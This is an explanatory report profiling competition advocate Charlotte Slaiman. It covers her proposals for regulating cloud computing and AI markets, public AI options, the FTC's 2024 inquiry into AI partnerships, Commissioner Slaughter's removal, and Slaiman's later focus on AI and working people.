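Cloud companies replace their chips every few years, whereas a railway car carries much the same load for decades. A price cap set too low could discourage cloud companies from buying new chips just when AI developers need more. Even a rule against discrimination would have to specify who gets new chips first when there aren't enough, since a fair price doesn't help a developer who has to wait for them. The proposal would be stronger if it began with published terms and a ban on favouritism, and used price controls only where those failed.

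Governments had at least begun collecting the facts a regulator would need. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025) cites official studies of the cloud market from Britain, France, the Netherlands and Japan, all published in 2022 or 2023. But as Tech Policy Press acknowledged, no one has successfully extended public utility law to a new industry in decades.

### Public AI options

A public AI option could mean several things. Garcia and colleagues described a publicly accessible model that a democratically accountable body would fund and govern. Public Knowledge later proposed "full-stack" options, which would also cover the underlying computing. Harvard's Ash Center defines public AI to also include utility-style regulation of private companies.

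Public computing would let Larch leave Nimbus. A public model would give Clause another supplier, even if Larch went out of business. The model would also let outsiders examine choices that private companies make out of public view, such as which political topics a chatbot avoids. These public alternatives were the newest part of the programme, since Slaiman had not called for a public social network or search engine in either of her 2021 testimonies.

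A public model would also be the most expensive part. The comments endorsed the National AI Research Resource, a plan to give researchers computing power and data, for which a federal task force had sought $2.6 billion over six years. By comparison, Microsoft reportedly invested $10 billion in OpenAI in January 2023. The National Science Foundation started a pilot of the research resource in 2024, but giving researchers computing power falls far short of running a model for the public. A public model would need new funding every year to keep up, as well as protection from politicians who disliked its answers.

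### The case for waiting

In May 2024, the Justice Department held a workshop with Stanford on competition in AI. Opponents of early intervention argued in written comments to the department that year that nobody yet knew enough about these markets to regulate them well.

Their best evidence was ChatGPT. Google and Meta had far more data and money than OpenAI, but OpenAI succeeded before they did. In *Contested Ground*, Farronato, Asoni and colleagues (2025) credited ChatGPT with the fastest growth of any consumer application in history. Some of them had advised Microsoft on its partnership with OpenAI, and Farronato later joined an Anthropic advisory council, but the speed of ChatGPT's growth isn't in dispute.

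On this view, a ban on partnerships could keep a startup out of the market, because it may have nobody but Microsoft to supply the billions of dollars' worth of computing it needs. Enforcers would also struggle to define the market. If chatbots compete with search engines, Google's position in search looks less secure, and a rule that treats them separately may miss the competition that matters most. CCIA, a trade association whose members include Google and Amazon, adds that rivals in neighbouring layers can restrain a company that seems dominant in its own.

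Rules can also favour companies that can afford to comply with them. Angela Zhang, a law professor in Hong Kong, had raised this with Slaiman on the 2021 panel. Slaiman answered that the argument deserved serious attention but was "not the end of the conversation", because lawmakers could aim the rules at gatekeepers alone. This approach works for Facebook, which had dominated social networking for a decade, but is harder in a young market where lawmakers would have to guess which companies will become gatekeepers.

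Zhang had proposed letting in more foreign competitors instead, and named TikTok as one that Facebook feared. In November 2025 a judge rejected the FTC's monopoly case against Facebook's parent company, largely because TikTok and YouTube had become close competitors. This supports Zhang, but the case also concerned Facebook's 2012 purchase of Instagram, and enforcers who wait for certainty may never learn how Instagram would have developed as an independent company.

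### The market in late 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the strongest public models, and the first two are newcomers. The open models that Garcia and colleagues hoped for, which anyone can download, also exist. Most come from China, including the best ones, which are some months behind the leaders. The market is much more competitive than Public Knowledge expected in 2024.

The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen very fast. Monopolists don't usually cut prices like that. But better chips and methods explain part of the fall, and a customer who always needs the newest model benefits less. The fall also weakens the argument that people need a public model to get cheap AI, though not the argument for an accountable one.

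Competition looks weaker in the lower layers of the AI stack. CCIA calls every layer intensely competitive, including chips, but Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker, keeps more than half of its revenue as profit, so it is not under much pressure to lower its prices. However, such margins also give customers a strong reason to design their own chips, as Google and Amazon do.

The newer laboratories have become less dependent on any one cloud company. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, and within a week OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon. Anthropic, which already had money from Amazon and Google, agreed that November to take up to $5 billion from Microsoft and buy $30 billion of computing from it. Barnett (2026) relied on non-exclusive ties like these in arguing against early intervention.

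But it would probably move to another company that also sells a competing model. In its agreement with Microsoft, OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of computing. OpenAI also loses a lot of money, so it has to keep its investors and suppliers happy, and some companies are both.

The advocates of waiting were therefore right about entry into the model market, while Public Knowledge's concern about computing has held up better. That favours rules for the cloud over a broad attack on partnerships. It also suggests that a nondiscrimination rule should cover companies according to what they control, because a rule written only for Big Tech would miss the power Anthropic and OpenAI now have over the apps built on their models.

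### AI safety

Of these texts, only the July 2023 comments have a section on AI safety, meaning the prevention of serious harm from AI systems. Garcia and colleagues considered human-level AI and human extinction unlikely, but thought the government still needed to reduce those risks. They did not want the risks to draw attention away from harms that were already happening, such as biased decisions and disinformation, and thought that work on present harms would also help officials understand the technology in the long run. They wanted an expert AI regulator that could make and enforce rules, alongside the agencies that already oversee particular industries.

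Safety and competition policy can conflict. More competitors may increase the pressure to release a model before anyone has tested it properly, while a few dominant companies may be easier to supervise but harder to control. The comments don't discuss this trade-off. The coalition letter and the 2024 essay are short arguments about corporate power, and neither discusses the risk of people losing control of AI. That omission could simply reflect their subject, and it doesn't show what Slaiman thought about the risk.

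## What has Slaiman done since leaving Public Knowledge?

Slaiman left Public Knowledge in early 2024 to become an attorney advisor to FTC Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter. The agency had just begun investigating the partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies. President Trump removed Slaughter in March 2025. Slaiman now works on how AI will affect working people, but has published little about it.

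### The move back to the FTC

Slaiman probably made the move on Monday 11 March 2024, though the biographies don't give a date. The FTC's *Leadership Calendar Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter March 2024* (2024) lists "Charlotte's First Day" on that day. The entry gives no surname, so it could refer to someone else, but the date fits the press coverage listed on Public Knowledge's website. On 8 January, CNN quoted Slaiman, as vice president, in an article about Apple's antitrust troubles. When the Justice Department sued Apple on 21 March, the group's legal director, John Bergmayer, spoke to reporters instead.

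The same list shows that Slaiman was vice president by 10 September 2023, less than two months after testifying to Congress as competition policy director. When Public Knowledge announced the promotion, it put Slaiman in charge of the policy team's work on every issue, not only competition. If the diary entry refers to Slaiman, Slaiman was vice president for less than eight months.

Slaiman was already talking publicly about AI companies by then. In October 2023, Slaiman spoke to *The Atlantic* about Big Tech's advantages over smaller companies for the article "The Future of AI Is GOMA" (GOMA stands for Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic). That is better evidence of Slaiman's own interest in the AI market than Public Knowledge's comments and essay, where Slaiman's part is uncertain. The essay seems to have come out on 27 February 2024, and if so, the timing barely allows for Slaiman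 to have written it.

### What an attorney advisor does

When FTC staff want to sue a company, settle a case or adopt a rule, they send the commissioners a recommendation. A commissioner's attorney advisor reads it, questions the people who wrote it and tells the commissioner where the evidence is weak. Advisors also negotiate with the other commissioners' offices and help to draft statements. The role differs from Slaiman's earlier FTC job, which involved helping to build a case, because an advisor has to decide whether a case built by other staff is good enough.

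The next month's diary, the FTC's *Leadership Calendar Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter April 2024* (2024), shows how busy Slaughter's days could be. On 23 April she met her own staff at 10 a.m. and had a half-hour briefing from agency staff at 12:30. At 1 p.m. she had an hour-long "party meeting", at which a company or person involved in a case can present their arguments directly to a commissioner. The commissioners then met in public at 2 p.m. Slaughter also had regular calls with the other commissioners, including both Republicans, and meetings with the agency's lawyers and economists.

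The FTC blacked out the case names in the diary before releasing it, and the entries don't show which advisers attended. "Charlotte" appears again on 15 April, for a half-hour mid-year review five weeks after Slaiman started. Slaughter held at least six of these reviews that month, so even a complete list of the office's cases would not show which ones Slaiman handled.

At the public meeting on 23 April, the commissioners voted three to two to ban most noncompete clauses, which stop workers from leaving to join a competitor. Slaughter voted for the ban. She had already voted to propose it in January 2023, more than a year before Slaiman arrived, so Slaiman probably did not influence her decision. A federal court in Texas struck down the ban in August 2024, before it took effect.

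Nothing connects Slaiman to the joint comment that the FTC and the Justice Department filed on repairing commercial soft-serve machines, though news of it came out in the week of "Charlotte's First Day". The comment supported a request from Public Knowledge and the repair company iFixit, which had asked the Copyright Office to let people bypass the machines' digital locks in order to fix them. The agencies must have been working on it before that week.

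Slaughter had strong views of her own on technology. In 2021 she published a paper with two colleagues on how algorithms can harm people and hold back competition. In January 2024 she said the FTC should not wait for Congress to pass a national privacy law before writing its own rules, according to *CES 2024*, the law firm Wiley Rein's account of her appearance at the CES technology show. Slaiman, her adviser, probably already agreed with much of this, so their agreement can't show who persuaded whom.

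Slaughter and her advisers may also disagree in private. An adviser can argue against a case and then help write the statement defending it. A commissioner may vote for a settlement she finds too weak because it is the best that three commissioners will accept. The FTC notes on Slaughter's page that her tweets represent her views alone, and readers should be similarly cautious about treating her votes as evidence of what her staff believed.

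### The inquiry into AI partnerships

On 25 January 2024, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to hand over information about their partnerships. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The companies had 45 days to respond, so their answers were due at about the time Slaiman probably started.

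The inquiry covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The FTC wanted the contracts, the companies' reasons for signing them, and their plans for new products. Public Knowledge and its allies had lacked this information when they complained to the White House about the same investments in December 2023.

FTC staff published their findings on 17 January 2025, three days before Trump took office. The cloud companies had received large equity stakes or rights to a share of the developers' revenue. Some also had the right to control certain decisions or be consulted on them. Some contracts limited how far the developer could work with other cloud companies. In return, the developers got money and cheaper computing, but had to spend much of the investment on their partner's cloud.

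This last term can make an investment cheaper for a cloud company than for other investors. Suppose a cloud company invests $1 billion in a developer, which must spend $800 million of it on the company's cloud. If the computing costs $500 million to provide, the cloud company earns a $300 million profit on it, and so effectively pays $700 million for shares that would cost a pension fund $1 billion. It can therefore outbid the pension fund and still have a lower net cost.

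The advantage depends on having spare computing capacity. If chips are so scarce that the cloud company could have sold the same capacity to someone else for $800 million, it gives up that revenue by serving the developer, and the shares cost it the full $1 billion. It may still want the deal for other reasons, such as early access to the developer's models.

The staff had three main concerns. Partnerships might make it harder for other AI companies to get computing power and engineers. They might make it expensive for a developer to switch clouds, because of the contract and because its engineers had built their systems around one company's chips. A cloud company might also learn technical and business secrets that its competitors could not get. If it had its own models, it could use those secrets against the developer it had invested in.

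These were warnings about what might happen, and the staff did not conclude that any partnership was illegal. Their strongest contribution was describing the contract terms, which outsiders could otherwise only piece together from leaks and press reports. The evidence on switching is now weaker, because OpenAI and Anthropic have both since signed large contracts with additional cloud companies.

All five commissioners voted to let the staff publish the report, although the two Republicans, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented in part. Slaughter's vote to publish doesn't show whether she would have supported a case against any of the companies. There is no evidence that Slaiman worked on the inquiry.

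The commissioners were more divided over Rytr, an AI writing tool that could write a detailed customer review from a few words. In September 2024 the FTC accused the company of giving its users the means to deceive people, because the reviews could include details the users had never supplied. Slaughter voted with the three-to-two majority. Ferguson and Holyoak objected to punishing a company for a tool that people could also use honestly. The FTC cancelled its order against Rytr in December 2025, when Ferguson was chairman.

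### Slaughter's removal

Trump removed Slaughter on 18 March 2025, along with Alvaro Bedoya, the only other Democratic commissioner. The FTC Act allowed a president to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The White House alleged none of these and said their service was inconsistent with the administration's priorities.

Slaughter sued. Her best precedent was *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), in which the Supreme Court upheld the same protection after President Roosevelt fired an FTC commissioner over policy differences. The government argued that because the Constitution gives executive power to the president, the president must be able to dismiss the officials who use it. A federal district court temporarily reinstated Slaughter, according to the encyclopedia entry *Rebecca Slaughter*. The Supreme Court then allowed Trump to keep her out of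 office while the case continued, according to another entry, *Rebecca Kelly Slaughter*.

In 2026 the court ruled for Trump and struck down the protection. The American Antitrust Institute's *Rapporteurs Report The FTC After Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), on a conference held that August, explains why the ruling affects more than who serves on the commission. The FTC investigates companies, prosecutes them, decides cases and writes rules. In the 1-800 Contacts case, for example, the commissioners acted as both prosecutor and judge. A president who can fire them for any reason can put pressure on them at every stage.

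Supporters of the ruling can reply that voters chose the president but not the commissioners. This is a good argument about policy, such as whether to focus the agency's budget on technology companies or hospitals. It is weaker when the commissioners act as judges, since a company's relationship with the White House should not decide its appeal.

The removals also had more immediate effects. The law firm Kelley Drye pointed out in *What's Next at FTC Following Firings of Democratic Commissioners* (2025) that Ferguson, as chairman, could quickly change the agency's procedures with Holyoak's support and without public comment. Such changes could give his office more power or settle any doubt about whether the agency still had enough commissioners to act.

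The removals also left no Democratic commissioner for someone like Slaiman to advise. By law, no more than three of the five commissioners can belong to the same party, but the president doesn't have to fill the other two seats. Opposition commissioners usually can't win a vote, but they can question the staff and publish dissents that courts and companies may use later, and they need advisers to do that well.

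It is less clear when Slaiman left the FTC. Project Liberty's speaker page still listed the FTC post as current in November 2024, and Slaiman's latest biography lists it as a past job. Slaiman may have stayed until Slaughter's removal, in which case the post lasted almost exactly a year. But Slaiman could also have left during the winter, or moved to another job at the agency for a while. Slaughter joined New York University School of Law as a senior fellow in September 2026 (Broadband Breakfast, *Former FTC Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter Joins NYU Law*, 2026).

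### AI and working people

The only description of Slaiman's present work is one sentence in an undated biography on the website of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a science policy nonprofit. FAS describes Slaiman as "strategizing" about how to make the transition to AI good for working people. The biography includes no project, employer or collaborators, so it is unclear whether Slaiman works for FAS, which also publishes policy proposals by outside contributors.

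Searches found no detailed programme, and no article, talk or interview from 2025 or 2026 in which Slaiman explains the idea. So it is unclear whether Slaiman wants to change how employers introduce AI, who owns it, how governments tax it, or something else. "Strategizing" may mean organising a campaign rather than writing policy.

Project Liberty's page, from Slaiman's time in government, described the Public Knowledge job as fighting for "stronger antitrust laws and enforcement". The newer FAS biography calls Slaiman an "activist" who helped build a coalition "to break up and regulate Big Tech". The change in wording may reflect greater freedom to speak rather than a change of mind, since an adviser at an enforcement agency has good reason to sound neutral about companies the agency may sue.

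The focus on working people is a clearer departure from Slaiman's earlier work. Her best-documented proposals were meant to help platform users, such as someone leaving Facebook, and businesses that depend on platforms, such as a shop selling through Amazon. More competition between AI companies could make AI cheaper, but employers can use cheap AI either to help their staff or to replace them. Competition policy alone doesn't determine which they do, so Slaiman would need other proposals to make sure workers benefit.
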